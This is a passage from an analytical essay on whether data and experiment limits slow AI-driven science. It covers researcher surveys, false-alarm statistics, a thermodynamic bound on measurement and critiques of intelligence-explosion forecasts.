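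Some scientists already report that testing ideas is becoming the slow step. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a study that includes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

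In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led a study in which researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week. Nearly half of those who saved time spent over a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Nearly a quarter of the researchers named experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu expects faster progress in computational fields, where researchers can test ideas entirely on a computer, though these fields are also short of computing power and good data.

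A backlog of untested hypotheses grows whenever ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them, even if each test takes a single observation, so the survey doesn't show that science has run into the lower bounds. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and can mostly do only certain chemistry experiments, while work with animals is much harder to automate. These are problems of engineering and cost. The study also didn't assess how good the untested hypotheses were. AI may not be the main source of them. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI data from mid-2026 in which generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 7 per cent of scientific requests to ChatGPT. In the Google study's sample of 15 million conversations with Gemini, 42 per cent were about data analysis and modelling.

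Testing more hypotheses produces more false alarms. If a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at the usual 5 per cent false alarm rate, and all of them are wrong, about 50 will look right. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, each test needs a threshold 1,000 times stricter, and a trial to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations then needs about 4,800 patients per arm instead of 1,568. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. An AI that could reliably discard the worst 900 ideas would help at least as much as one that produced 1,000 more, but *LabBench*'s results suggest that present agents are bad at choosing what to test first.

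Physics also sets a minimum cost for an experiment. Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, applies known results on the thermodynamics of computing to a laboratory that measures something, updates its beliefs and then erases the record to reuse the memory. One such cycle takes work of at least

$$W \ge k_B T\,\big(I + H(Y)\big),$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the temperature, $I$ is the information gained about the world and $H(Y)$ is the information in the recorded outcome, both in natural units. The $I$ term is the cost of measuring and the $H(Y)$ term is the cost of erasing. For the coin that is either fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time, one toss teaches the learner 0.07 bits but leaves a record of 0.93 bits, so at most about 7 per cent of the work goes into knowledge of the coin. With a small energy budget, the budget limits what the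 laboratory can learn. With a large one, it learns everything there is to know about the question and further work is wasted.

Rao describes the bound as a best case, not a tight limit for real equipment. At room temperature it is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. An experiment that yields ten bits from one kilowatt-hour uses about $10^{26}$ times as much energy per bit. Thermodynamics therefore puts no practical limit on a superhuman scientist. Almost all of the energy that experiments use today could in principle be saved, but the number of observations cannot be reduced in the same way.

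### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of very fast AI progress mostly concern data for training AI, which the lower bounds on new observations affect only indirectly. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems inside a data centre improve AI faster and faster. Forethought expects progress to slow because AI will have little to read about techniques it has just invented, and because training data will be harder to improve once they are better than human experts can produce. The group would be surprised if these two problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

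Part of the argument is that AI will invent learning methods at least as data-efficient as people. No lower bound rules out matching people, since people already learn from that much data. AI could also surpass people wherever they are far from the limit, but the bounds give no reason to expect the same gain in every task. Forethought adds that learning methods transfer well between fields, citing AlphaZero, which mastered both chess and Go with one method. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that such a method must rely on something the fields have in common. Whether digital tasks have enough in common with laboratory work is an empirical question.

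The bounds also apply to AI research, where the observations are training runs. Suppose the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs that differ only in their random starting values. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about four runs of each recipe, but detecting one of 0.002 takes 98. Nobody can afford 98 runs of the largest models, so researchers have to rely on small runs and hope the result carries over. Forethought treats this kind of problem as a shortage of computing power, and accepts that such a shortage could very plausibly prevent the intelligence explosion. So a statistical limit may matter more to its conclusion than the title suggests.

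Forethought expects AI to learn most jobs quickly after an intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that job, which is enough for ordinary tasks. But at normal working hours, that is about 670,000 hours of recordings, and an emergency that arises once in a million hours has only about an even chance of appearing in them. The recordings also can't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run.

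*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Its main evidence is how quickly AI has come to solve hard problems in mathematics, where it can check its answers. AI research also has measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The data limits barely affect this forecast, because matching the best experts takes no more observations than those experts had. They matter more for the next step, from AI as good as the best biologists to a rapid series of discoveries in biology, where the analogy with mathematics is weakest because developing a new drug requires measurements.

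In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests measuring progress by how fast an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. This would be a good test of whether the AI can think of the theory. But texts that old contain neither the drift in Mercury's orbit nor Maxwell's equations, so even a perfect reasoner would have little reason to prefer relativity to Newton's theory.

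The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that there will be an explosion, and estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam's reasons include diminishing returns and the growing resources needed to keep up the pace, though Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The lower bounds don't settle whether Naam or Patel is right about AI research. Measuring a quantity twice as precisely takes four times the data, but Naam's estimate is based on how much progress AI research has got from its resources, and most of that progress did not consist of measuring a fixed quantity more precisely. A new architecture or a better way of filtering text is more like finding the form of a law, which can save a great deal of data at once.

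If AI matches the best medical researchers by 2030 and designs a cancer-prevention trial that year with ten years of follow-up, the results will arrive in 2040 at the earliest. Getting them sooner would require an earlier sign that reliably predicts cancer. The evidence that such a sign is reliable may already be in old patient records, or it may not exist yet.
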